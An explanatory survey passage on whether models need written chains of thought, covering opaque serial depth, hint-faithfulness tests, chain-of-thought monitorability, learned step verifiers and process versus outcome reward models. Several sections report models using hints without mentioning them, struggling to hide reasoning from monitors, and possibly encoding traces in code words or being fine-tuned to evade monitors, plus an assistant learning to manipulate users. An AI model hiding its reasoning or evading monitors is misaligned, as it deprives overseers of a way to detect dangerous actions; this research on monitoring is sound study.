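If the answer requires a circuit of depth N and one pass provides depth D, then producing the trace requires depth at least N − D. Restating the question or adding polite phrases doesn't help, because a shallow circuit could write those.

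A few informative tokens are not enough either, since a shallow circuit can try every trace of logarithmic length at once.

The argument shows that information must appear in the text, but not that a person can read it. Suppose a model assigns a common English word to each of the 120 orders of five objects, and writes these words instead of the running products. The trace still contains all the information the argument requires, and it passes a replay check. But a reader without the code sees only unrelated words, and checking individual steps requires a multiplication table translated into those words.

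Depth also limits models less in practice than the asymptotic results suggest. A model with about 20 layers could in principle combine a million permutations by multiplying them in pairs, and the largest current models have more layers than that. The theorem does not imply that these models must write out any steps for such a list. The argument is stronger for tasks with no known parallel shortcut, such as evaluating an arbitrary deep circuit.

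*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes whether a model needs to write out its reasoning (necessity) from whether it tends to (propensity). On an easy problem, a model may write honest steps only because it learned to imitate people who do. Further training could remove that habit without reducing the model's ability to solve the problem.

### Measuring the depth between tokens

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the necessity argument into a number for actual models. They treat an entire run as one large circuit, in which each gate combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. They then mark some nodes as interpretable, usually the input and every written token. The opaque serial depth is

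max over interpretable nodes u of Depth(f_u)

where f_u is the function that computes u from earlier interpretable nodes. Depth(f) is the smallest depth of any polynomial-size circuit for f. Without the limit on size, a giant lookup table could make almost any computation look shallow.

Adding n numbers two at a time takes about log₂ n levels, so a sum of 4,096 numbers has depth 12. Counting in this way through every operation of a forward pass gives the following upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models:

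| Model | Bound for a text of T tokens | At the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the bound for the largest model. If every way of doing a task requires a chain of more than 11,662 such operations, that model has to put some intermediate results into its tokens. The bound does not show that the model can use its depth well. Most of that depth is additions inside matrix multiplications, and a model may need a whole layer for one step of reasoning.

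Architecture matters much more than model size. The next table uses L for the number of layers, D for the width and T for the number of tokens, and omits constant factors.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a written trace | L (log T + log D) |
| Network with recurrent layers and a written trace | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that feeds vectors back instead of tokens, for C steps | C · L (log T + log D) |
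| Model with an unreadable memory that persists between queries | no bound in terms of L, D and T |

If Gemma 3 27B fed back vectors for 1,000 steps, its bound would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million.

The figures depend entirely on which nodes count as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule. Tokens count only if the model first learned them by imitating human-readable material, if nobody has added new symbols without such a meaning, and if developers have not trained the model to use the tokens as a code for something else, such as internal vectors. For a standard transformer, their version of the depth is roughly

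L · (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a million tokens of text would have a depth of about 9,300, and doubling its width would add only 400. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

If ordinary training gradually makes a chain of thought unreadable, the rule still counts its tokens as interpretable, and the depth stays the same. A low depth therefore limits how much serial computation can happen between tokens, but does not guarantee that anyone can understand the tokens. Sheffield and colleagues accept this important gap in return for a measure that developers can calculate before training.

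Looped models are harder to classify. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, but developers can easily add more loops. OpenAI has begun to use this technique, also called recurrent depth, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the current models could still be two or three times as deep as their immediate predecessors.

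A limit on the number of loops is reassuring only if tokens are the sole route from late layers back to early ones. If early layers at one position can read vectors that late layers produced at an earlier position, the chain of hidden computation can continue from token to token, even when each token gets only a few loops.

Researchers also measure how much models can do without a written trace. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* found that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve, half the time, problems that take a typical competition entrant 3.5 minutes. The model itself estimated the human times. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough figure of 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra on a wider set of tasks, few of which were still too hard for the model. The same researchers had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.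 The range of problems that require a written trace seems to be shrinking faster than they expected.

### Hints that models do and do not mention

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the answers, for example that an expert chose C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. Anthropic ran such a test on reasoning models in 2025. According to a summary by Brauer and colleagues, the traces often mentioned fewer than 20 per cent of the hints the models had used, but considerably more in some settings.

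How often a model acknowledges a hint can vary greatly with the kind of hint, so a single percentage for its faithfulness would hide the difference. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

None of this contradicts the necessity argument, because copying an answer from the prompt takes hardly any serial computation, and a single pass can do it without written steps. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues therefore tested harder hints in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Models often used simple hints without mentioning them, but when a hint took several steps to work out, unmentioned use fell close to the level without any hint.

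The same team also gave models tasks that they could do well only with a chain of thought. Without substantial help, the models struggled to complete these tasks while hiding their reasoning from a monitor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this as evidence that the text is interpretable. But they expect that enough fine-tuning would teach a model to evade the monitor, since transformers can in theory hide messages in ordinary text without detection.

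METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning, rather than as the model's account of its own reasoning. A model can need the notes on this scratchpad even when they leave out a great deal.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

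Monitoring does not require a complete account of the computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use the trace to tell if the model is taking dangerous actions. A trace that states a plan to deceive the user is useful to the monitor even if it skips most of the arithmetic and is therefore unfaithful in its details.

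OpenAI researchers built three kinds of evaluation for this purpose, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe:

| Evaluation | What the monitor must work out from the trace |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether the researchers changed the prompt, for instance by adding a hint |
| Process | Which steps the model used to reach a correct answer to a hard question |
| Outcome property | Whether the response has a certain property, such as a hidden flaw |

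In each case the researchers know the truth, so they can score the monitor. These tests measure what a reader can learn about the run. A proof with one false line would fail a step check, but it may still reveal the model's method perfectly.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, states that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

The effect of loops on monitoring is still unclear. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares four loops with eight in two small models. For monitors given only the model's actions, the score on one legal task fell from 93 to 32 per cent in the 1.4-billion-parameter model but rose from 96 to 99 per cent in the 2.6-billion-parameter model. On some tasks the decline was smaller when the monitor also had the trace, which suggests that the trace remained somewhat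 useful for monitoring as the hidden computation got deeper.

A high score on the task is no substitute for these tests. *RFEval* (2026) inserts a passage of reasoning that argues for a wrong conclusion and checks whether the model's answer follows from it. A model that relies on the text then gives the wrong answer, so being faithful lowers its accuracy. After adjustment for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09 (95 per cent interval −0.14 to 0.31), which is consistent with a moderate link but not a strong one. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also finds no consistent association between unfaithfulness and correctness, but it finds that models tend to be less certain of answers that depend on the written steps in unexpected ways.

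## Learning a step verifier from examples

When a chain of thought multiplies a list of permutations, a verifier can check each step by looking it up in a table. Nobody has such a table for sentences like "the function is continuous on a closed interval, so it has a maximum", so a verifier for ordinary language has to learn what counts as a valid step from traces that people have marked.

In 2025, Balcan and colleagues worked out how many marked traces this takes. Their verifier h reads a problem and the beginning of a trace, and outputs "yes" if the last step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. To check a whole trace, it runs on step 1, then on steps 1 and 2, and so on. The trace passes if every output is "yes". Otherwise, the first "no" marks the faulty step. For the equation 3(x − 2) = x + 4, a trace might look like this:

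| Step | Text | Right output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x − 6 = x + 4 | yes |
| 2 | 2x = −2 | no |
| 3 | x = −1 | either |

Step 2 should be 2x = 10. After a faulty step, the output no longer matters, because the trace has already failed.

The learner chooses a verifier from a set H of candidates, and the theory assumes at first that one of them is perfect. The number of examples the learner needs depends on what the verifier must guarantee and what the training data contain. The last column below is for 2^20 candidates (about a million) and a 99 per cent chance that training succeeds.

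| Guarantee | Training data | Learner's method | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on at most 5% of traces from a fixed source | Random traces, with the first faulty step marked | Pick any candidate that gets every training trace right | 370 traces |
| No errors on any trace, for 95% of problems | Problems with all of their few correct traces | Pick any candidate that accepts these traces and rejects every step that leaves them | 370 problems |
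| No faulty trace accepted, and at least 90% of correct traces accepted for 95% of problems | Problems with one random correct trace each | Accept a trace only if every remaining candidate accepts it | 145 million traces |

### Low error on a fixed source of traces

Suppose the traces come at random from a fixed source, some correct and some faulty. The verifier errs on a trace if it rejects a correct one or fails to identify the first faulty step. The learner wants an error rate of at most ε, and accepts a probability δ that the training sample misleads it. The number of traces m that it needs follows from a short argument:

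1. Call a candidate bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad candidate gets a random trace right with probability at most 1 − ε.
2. It gets all m training traces right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the probability that any of them gets every training trace right is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
4. This is at most δ if m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

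With |H| = 2^20, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the two logarithms are 13.86 and 4.61, and their sum divided by 0.05 is about 370. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 14 traces. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the traces. For infinite sets of candidates, Balcan and colleagues replace ln |H| with the product of the VC dimension and the logarithm of the maximum trace length. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way.

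The bound is useful for choosing among finished verifiers. Picking the best of 1,000 language models would take about 230 marked traces if one of them were perfect. The bound is much less informative about training such a model from scratch. A network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(128 billion) possible settings, so the formula gives 1.8 trillion traces. Neural networks usually learn from far fewer examples than such counts suggest, for reasons this theory does not cover.

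If no candidate is perfect, the learner can pick the one with the fewest errors on the training examples. The number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and in the example it rises to about 15,300. The guarantee is also weaker, because it only ensures that the chosen verifier's error rate is at most 5 percentage points above the best candidate's.

### A generator that tries again

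A generator that receives feedback soon stops producing traces like those in the training data. If the verifier rejects step 7, the generator will naturally replace that step and try again until some version passes. The trace that finally passes may be wrong, for two reasons.

Repeated attempts alone can get a faulty trace accepted. Suppose the verifier accepts 1 per cent of faulty traces and the generator cannot solve the problem, so all its attempts are faulty. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

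The revised traces also come from a different source than the training traces. A 5 per cent error rate is an average, so the verifier may fail on every trace of a kind that makes up 5 per cent of the training source, or on kinds that never occurred there. Retrying steers the generator towards errors the verifier misses, because the verifier rejects traces whose errors it catches. Balcan and colleagues point out that the verifier's feedback may therefore invalidate its guarantee.

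### Rejecting every faulty trace

Trustable verification is a stronger goal. For all but a fraction ε of problems, the verifier must reject every faulty trace, no matter how a generator produced it. Only the problems still have to come from a fixed source.

The learner does not have to see every possible faulty trace if each problem has only a few correct traces and a reference solver supplies them all. The correct traces form a tree, which branches where two solutions diverge. Every faulty trace leaves this tree at some step, so a verifier that rejects each first step off the tree rejects every faulty trace. If a trace has 50 steps with 100 options for each, there are 10^100 possible traces, but a problem with one correct trace has only 50 × 99 = 4,950 first steps off the tree. The learner can generate these itself as examples of errors. The earlier proof then works with problems in place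 of traces, which is why the number 370 appears twice in the table.

The drawback is that a trace now counts as correct only if it is one of the reference solver's traces. If the solver reduces 12/24 by dividing both numbers by 12, the verifier must reject a trace that divides by 2 and then by 6, although both steps are valid.

If there is only one correct trace and there are few options at each step, a verifier that rejects the first wrong step is enough to generate the trace. As in the Unique-SAT example, a program can try the options at each step until the verifier accepts one, which takes at most 5,000 queries here. Conversely, anyone who can generate the correct trace can check another trace by comparing the two.

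When steps are written in ordinary language with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token steps. No program can try them all, so a good verifier doesn't automatically provide a generator. A program can't list all the wrong steps either, so training the verifier this way is also impractical.

### One correct trace per problem

Most problems have many correct solutions, but a dataset typically contains only one. A step that differs from the given solution may belong to another correct one, so the learner can no longer use such steps as examples of errors.

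Balcan and colleagues handle this with extreme caution. Their learner keeps every candidate that accepts all the training traces, and accepts a new trace only if all the remaining candidates do. The perfect candidate is always among them, so this combined verifier never accepts a faulty trace for any problem. It may, however, reject correct ones. To ensure that it rejects at most a fraction η of the correct traces, for all but a fraction ε of problems, it needs about

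(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε)

training traces. The number of candidates now appears without a logarithm, because the learner's output is a combination of candidates. There are 2^|H| possible combinations, and the logarithm of that number is |H| ln 2. With η = 0.1 and the other values as before, the formula gives 145 million traces, almost 400,000 times as many as for the fixed source.

No method can avoid this growth in general. Suppose the possible traces for a problem fall into |H| groups, exactly one group is faulty, and each candidate rejects a different group. A correct trace rules out only its own group as the faulty one. After |H|/4 training traces, at least three-quarters of the groups are still unseen. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct traces must accept traces from many unseen groups, and with probability at least one-third it accepts a faulty trace. With 2^20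 candidates, 262,144 traces are therefore too few to reliably reject faulty traces while accepting even half of the correct ones.

The number of traces needed is again logarithmic in the number of candidates if the combined verifier is itself a candidate. Suppose there are 20 possible rules of inference, an unknown subset of them is valid, and each candidate accepts the rules in one subset. There are then 2^20 candidates, as before. The combined verifier accepts exactly the rules that occur in the training traces, so it is one of these candidates. The short proof therefore applies, and about 3,700 traces are enough.

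### Learning from each mistake

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a verifier that receives traces one at a time, without assuming a fixed source. The generator may adapt to the verifier's decisions. For each trace, the verifier predicts where the first faulty step is, or that there is none. An expert then reveals the right answer, and the verifier corrects its rule if necessary. The aim is to limit the verifier's total number of mistakes, however long the sequence of traces.

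Soundness mistakes, in which the verifier accepts a faulty step, are counted separately from completeness mistakes, in which it rejects a correct one. Soundness mistakes are usually worse because the system then builds on the faulty step. After a wrongful rejection, the system can get another step from the generator.

If accepting a faulty step and rejecting a correct one count equally as mistakes, the verifier can follow the majority of the remaining candidate verifiers. Each time the majority is wrong, it discards at least half of the candidates, so with 2^20 candidates it makes at most 20 mistakes. A verifier that must never accept a faulty step has to reject a step whenever even one remaining candidate does. Each mistake may then eliminate only one candidate, so the verifier can make as many as 1,048,575 mistakes.

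That happens if exactly one of 2^20 possible steps is faulty and each candidate rejects a different step. The cautious verifier rejects each new step until the expert confirms that it is correct. A verifier allowed one soundness mistake can instead accept every step until the faulty one appears, and accepting that step is its only mistake.

The best trade-off for a given set of candidates depends on a number called the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension. It is defined by a game in which an opponent chooses a step, sees the verifier's output and declares it wrong. The opponent's declarations must remain consistent with at least one candidate. The dimension is the total number of mistakes the opponent can force when the verifier may make at most k soundness mistakes. Balcan and colleagues prove that some verifier never makes more mistakes than this, and that no deterministic verifier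 can guarantee fewer.

When the candidates disagree about a step, the optimal verifier calculates how many more mistakes the opponent could force after a wrong "yes" and after a wrong "no". A wrong "yes" uses up one of the k allowed soundness mistakes. The verifier then gives the answer that, if wrong, would let the opponent force fewer further mistakes. Once it has no soundness mistakes left, it rejects every step on which the candidates disagree.

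A general bound in the paper gives these limits for any set of 2^20 candidates:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Limit on all mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 1,447 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 71 |
| 19 or more | 20 |

Some sets are much easier than these limits suggest. In the puzzle where a farmer must ferry a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river, a verifier can start with an empty list of legal moves and add each move that it wrongly rejects. The puzzle has 20 legal moves, counting each direction separately, so this verifier makes at most 20 mistakes and never accepts an illegal move. But for some infinite sets, no finite limit exists unless the verifier is allowed a certain number of soundness mistakes.

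If the harm from each kind of mistake is known, the verifier can minimise the total harm instead. In the example with one faulty step among 2^20, perfect soundness is worthwhile only if accepting the faulty step does at least a million times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

### Amplifying a weak generator

A step verifier can also make a poor generator much better. Balcan and colleagues call a generator α-good for a problem if, after any correct beginning it produces, its next step is correct with probability at least α. If α is 0.2 and the solution has 50 steps, the generator alone might write a correct trace with probability only 0.2^50 (about 10^(−35)), so sampling whole traces and checking each one at the end would be impractical.

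Now suppose an ideal verifier checks each step as soon as the generator proposes it. The system keeps the first step that passes and moves on to the next. With up to 30 tries, it finds a correct step with probability

1 − 0.8^30 ≈ 0.9988

and it completes all 50 steps with probability 0.9988^50, or about 94 per cent. It needs around five tries per step on average, so about 250 in total. If 30 tries in a row fail, it outputs "I don't know".

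The paper sets the number of tries per step at (1/α) ln(NL/δ), where L is the number of steps, N is the number of generators and δ is the failure probability. For one generator and a failure probability of 1 per cent, that is 43 tries. Several generators can be used together, as long as at least one of them is α-good at each step. For example, one might handle the calculus in a proof and another the geometry.

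With a learned verifier, the guarantee has separate terms for completeness and soundness mistakes. Suppose the generator is α-good for 90 per cent of problems, the verifier makes a completeness mistake on at most 4 per cent and a soundness mistake on at most 1 per cent, and the allowance for running out of tries is 1 per cent. The system then outputs a wrong trace for at most 1 per cent of problems and "I don't know" for at most 10 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 16 per cent.

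Training such a verifier can take a lot of expert time. The learner runs the generator on training problems, has the current verifier accept or reject each proposed step, and asks the expert to find the verifier's mistakes. With 43 tries for each of 50 steps, one problem requires up to 2,150 judgements. If each problem has only a few correct traces and a dataset lists them all, the learner can check steps against the dataset instead of asking the expert.

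Balcan and colleagues prove that learning from recordings of the generator working with a perfect verifier, though simpler than interactive training, can be much less effective, because the recordings contain no wrongful rejections. In their example, a wrongful rejection makes the generator propose one particular faulty step half the time, and the learned verifier isn't exposed to that step until the verifier is in use. The learner may need more recordings, by a factor proportional to the VC dimension, to make soundness mistakes as rare as interactive training does without rejecting many correct steps.

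The example is artificial because the generator's behaviour depends on whether a rejection was wrongful, and a real generator could not have that information. But the underlying problem is realistic, since a language model may well produce a worse step after a correct one fails a check.

### How errors accumulate

A small error rate per step can produce a large error rate per trace. Suppose a verifier rejects 0.1 per cent of correct steps and its errors are independent. A correct trace of 1,000 steps then passes with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. For 95 per cent of such traces to pass, the verifier could reject only about one correct step in 20,000. If the errors are not independent, a rate of 0.1 per cent per step could let through anywhere from none to 99.9 per cent of these traces. None pass if each trace contains exactly one error, and 99.9 per cent pass if the verifier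 rejects every step in 0.1 per cent of the traces and no steps in the rest.

Wrongful rejections do less harm when the generator can try again. The next table is for the earlier generator, which is right 20 per cent of the time and has 30 tries for each of 50 steps. Errors are again assumed to be independent.

| Verifier | Probability of a correct trace |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 94% |
| Rejects 10% of correct steps | 88% |
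| Accepts 0.1% of faulty steps | 77% |
| Accepts 1% of faulty steps | 13% |

The last figure is so low because the generator proposes four faulty steps for every correct one. Out of 1,000 proposals, the verifier accepts the 200 correct ones and 8 of the 800 faulty ones, so nearly 4 per cent of accepted steps are wrong. Few 50-step traces are therefore free of errors. A verifier for a weak generator must have a much lower error rate than would seem necessary from looking at single steps.

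*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how errors build up in verifiers that output a score estimating how promising an unfinished text is. The system favours next tokens with high scores. In one example, the tokens *a*, *b* and *c* are equally likely, and a text is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The system should therefore choose *a* and *b* equally often, but the learned score is 10 per cent too high after every *a*, so it chooses *a* 52.4 per cent of the time.

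In a text of 100 tokens, the difference is hardly noticeable. In 10,000 tokens, the system writes about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000. Random variation is only around 50 either way, so the system's texts barely overlap with what it should produce. Its texts are all still acceptable, since none contains a c, but they are less varied than they should be.

In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the score lags one token behind, so it is useless for choosing the next token but shows whether the previous choice was good. A system can use that information only if it can go back, so they propose VGB, an algorithm that sometimes deletes the latest token, with a probability that depends on the scores. They prove that, for a broad class of errors in the score, the result does not get worse as texts get longer. In experiments with balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB reproduced the intended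 distribution better than simpler sampling methods. The system in *Verify to Amplify* never revises a step it has accepted, and the paper lists limited backtracking among its open questions.

### What makes a step correct

Both papers on learning verifiers assume that the problem and the earlier steps determine whether a step is correct. The verifier may read all the earlier steps, so the assumption allows for errors that depend on many of them. For example, the verifier can tell that the ninth booking takes a travel plan over budget by adding its price to those of the first eight. But checking late steps in a long trace involves a lot of reading.

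The assumption is harder to defend for judgments about the size of a step. In mathematics, every theorem follows from the axioms, so a "proof" that consists only of the theorem contains no invalid inference. A correct step must therefore also follow obviously enough, and what counts as obvious depends on the reader. If experts draw the line in different places, their labels conflict and no candidate can be perfect. The learner can then at best do nearly as well as the best available candidate, and this requires more examples.

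A perfect verifier may also exist as a mathematical function that no one can compute in practice. In the debate about a large composite number, for example, nobody could find the false claim without factoring the number. The sample sizes above don't account for this difficulty, because they measure the number of examples and not the computing time. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms may not be computationally efficient.

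A trace can fail to solve the problem even if every step is valid, like the one that reduced 12/24 only to 6/12. Testing the last step is enough to catch this in a finished trace. In the river puzzle, for example, the verifier accepts the final move only if everyone has reached the other bank.

While a generator is still writing, it can take a valid step that makes a solution impossible. Such a step must not count as correct, because the amplification theorem requires a good chance of a correct next step after every correct beginning. The expert therefore has to judge both whether a step is valid and whether it leaves a solution possible. A teacher marking homework can often do this, but for a satisfiability problem it amounts to solving the problem, as the Unique-SAT example showed. Many recent process reward models, which score the individual steps of a trace, estimate the probability that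 an unfinished trace will lead to a correct one. Balcan and colleagues leave the theory of such scores to future work.

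## Training on step labels or on final answers

A person has to read and understand each step of a trace to label it, but a program can label the final answer to a mathematics exercise by comparing it with an answer key. Developers therefore have far more labels for answers than for steps, and they want to know how much worse a verifier is when it is trained only on answer labels.

A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels for individual steps and scores each step. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from one label per solution, usually whether the final answer is right, and scores the solution as a whole. Both are normally language models that take the problem and all the steps as input, so an ORM can use the reasoning in its score even though its training label covers only the outcome.

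### School problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Their 70-billion-parameter generator wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the system selected one.

The ORM learned from 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 training problems, graded against the answer key. For the PRM, annotators looked for the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. A major mistake was a false statement or a step that the generator would have to undo to reach the correct solution, so even a valid step could be labeled a mistake.

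Some generators in the table below learned to imitate the written solutions in GSM8K. Others saw only five worked examples and then trained on their own solutions that reached the right answer. The last column gives the share of right answers whose solution contained at least one wrong step, estimated from 200 solutions per system.

| Generator learned from | Selection by | Wrong answers | Right answers with wrong reasoning |
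|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models trained on final answers got almost as many answers right as models trained on written solutions, but more of their derivations were faulty. Some of the faults were minor. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly calculates that he uses 12 masks in two days, but along the way it writes that he goes out "6 face masks every day".

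Annotators also disagreed about which steps were wrong. The figure of 19.8 per cent is the midpoint between 7.9 per cent, if both annotators had to object, and 31.7 per cent, if one objection was enough.

The experiment can't distinguish the ORM from the PRM. The difference between 4.4 and 3.5 per cent is about two solutions out of 200. The PRM also started from the trained ORM's parameters, so it had already learned from the answer labels.

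The ORM's judgements of individual steps agreed with the annotators' step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. If so, the ORM learned to use the trace as a witness without training on step labels. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

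Training on the solutions the ORM rated highest, instead of on all those with right answers, also cut the rate of wrong reasoning from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent for the generator that had seen only five worked examples.

### Harder problems and more labels

In 2023, OpenAI researchers repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) used the base version of GPT-4 and competition problems from the MATH dataset. The paper's own dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for cases such as a valid step that was misleading or a poor idea.

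The researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that the current PRM scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Such a solution is certain to contain a step that the PRM misjudges, so labeling it makes good use of the annotators' time. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

The trained PRM gives a probability for every step in a single forward pass over the solution, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. At 0.95 per step, a solution with 10 steps scores 0.60 and one with 30 steps scores 0.21, so this scoring rule tends to favour short solutions.

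| Selection by | 500 MATH problems, 1,860 solutions each | 234 recent exam questions, 100 solutions each |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| ORM | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The PRM's lead on MATH grew with the number of solutions to choose from. This would be expected if the ORM is more likely to score convincing wrong solutions highly, since a larger pool contains more of them. On the exam questions in calculus, chemistry and physics, the ORM did worse than a majority vote. It beat the vote overall only because of the mathematics competition questions, where it scored 49.1 per cent against the vote's 32.8 per cent.

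These results do not isolate the effect of step labels. The ORM trained on about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, but its solutions were sampled at random rather than selected for convincing mistakes. Grading by the answer key also marked solutions as correct when they reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with much smaller models, all trained on identical sets of solutions. Since human labels for so many solutions would have been too expensive, the large PRM took the annotators' place. The small models learned from one of three kinds of label:

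- the large PRM's judgement of each step, up to the first mistake
- the large PRM's judgement of the whole solution
- the answer key's judgement of the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM were clearly better than labels from the answer key. Step labels and the PRM's whole-solution labels contain the same information about a correct solution, so the gap between their results shows the value of knowing where the mistake is in an incorrect one. The gap between the PRM's whole-solution labels and the answer key shows the harm done by solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

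This is the best evidence in either paper that step labels help. Its main weakness is that the small models were trained on another model's labels, including the wrong ones. All of these tests graded the selected solution by its final answer, so they don't show how often that solution contained a wrong step.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, leaves open how far the result extends beyond mathematics. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of supervision to differ more in other domains. For example, an assistant trained to maximise reported satisfaction might learn to manipulate its users, and step labels would weaken that incentive. But step labels require people who understand the steps. A program can measure a chip layout's power consumption, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

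### What totals reveal about steps

The experiments might favour step labels because answers contain too little information or because the training methods use that information badly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue for the second explanation. They study reinforcement learning, in which a policy chooses an action in each state and receives rewards. A run has H steps, and the total reward is between 0 and 1. With process supervision, the learner sees the reward for every step. With outcome supervision, it sees the same states and actions but only the total. (*The Critical Horizon* (2026) also defines an intermediate case, with a label on every k-th step.)

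Totals can reveal which steps were good if the data contain enough different combinations. Here is an example with two steps and two possible actions, A and B:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 |
| A | B | 0.2 |
| B | A | 0.4 |
| B | B | 0.1 |

Choosing A instead of B adds 0.1 at step 1 and 0.3 at step 2, so A is better at both steps. The totals don't determine whether A adds 0.1 or 0.2 at step 1, because a different value at step 2 can compensate. This ambiguity doesn't matter, since every run has the same total either way.

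Jia and colleagues' general method is to pick the step rewards whose sums best fit the observed totals, fill them in as if they were real labels, and pass the data to any algorithm designed for process supervision.

The method needs data that cover the situations the new policy will encounter. For a new policy π and the policy that collected the data, the coverage coefficient is

C = max over all states s and actions a of P_π(s, a) / P_data(s, a)

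where P is the probability that a run passes through state s and takes action a there. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the state is just the number of the step, and the data come from choosing A or B by coin flips. If the new policy always chooses A, each of its choices appears in half of the recorded runs, so C is 2. Its complete run of 20 A's has a probability of only about one in a million in the data. A method that had to see whole runs would need a coefficient of about a million.

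The theorem needs only the smaller coefficient. With n recorded runs and a finite set R of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the estimated value of the new policy is off by at most about

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a fixed error, n therefore grows in proportion to C · H³. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcomes are statistically no harder to learn from than steps, up to polynomial factors in H. These factors may still be large in practice, since doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound on n by eight.

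### Why the errors cannot hide

The difficulty in the proof is that errors in the estimated step rewards might cancel in the recorded runs but not in the new policy's runs. For example, an error of +0.3 at one step might always be followed by an error of −0.3 at the next in the recorded runs, but a new policy might combine two positive errors.

The proof rules this out using the Markov property: what happens after a state does not depend on how the run reached it. Suppose half the runs reach a state with an accumulated error of +0.3 and the other half with −0.3. The same continuations follow in both cases, so they cannot cancel both errors, and some of the totals in the data will not fit. If the totals do fit, the accumulated error must be almost the same each time a run reaches that state.

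Each frequently visited state thus has its own nearly fixed error. A step from one such state to another adds roughly the difference between their errors, and these differences cancel over a complete run, whichever policy chose the steps. States that are rare in the data may have larger errors, but the new policy visits them at most C times as often as the old one.

### When the state is the whole text

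For a language model, the state is usually the entire text so far, so two solutions that begin differently never reach the same state, and the last state contains the whole run. In the example with 20 coin flips, C rises from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues note this when they apply their result to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains language models on pairs of better and worse answers. The theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee for ordinary chains of thought, unless solutions that begin differently can count as reaching the same state.

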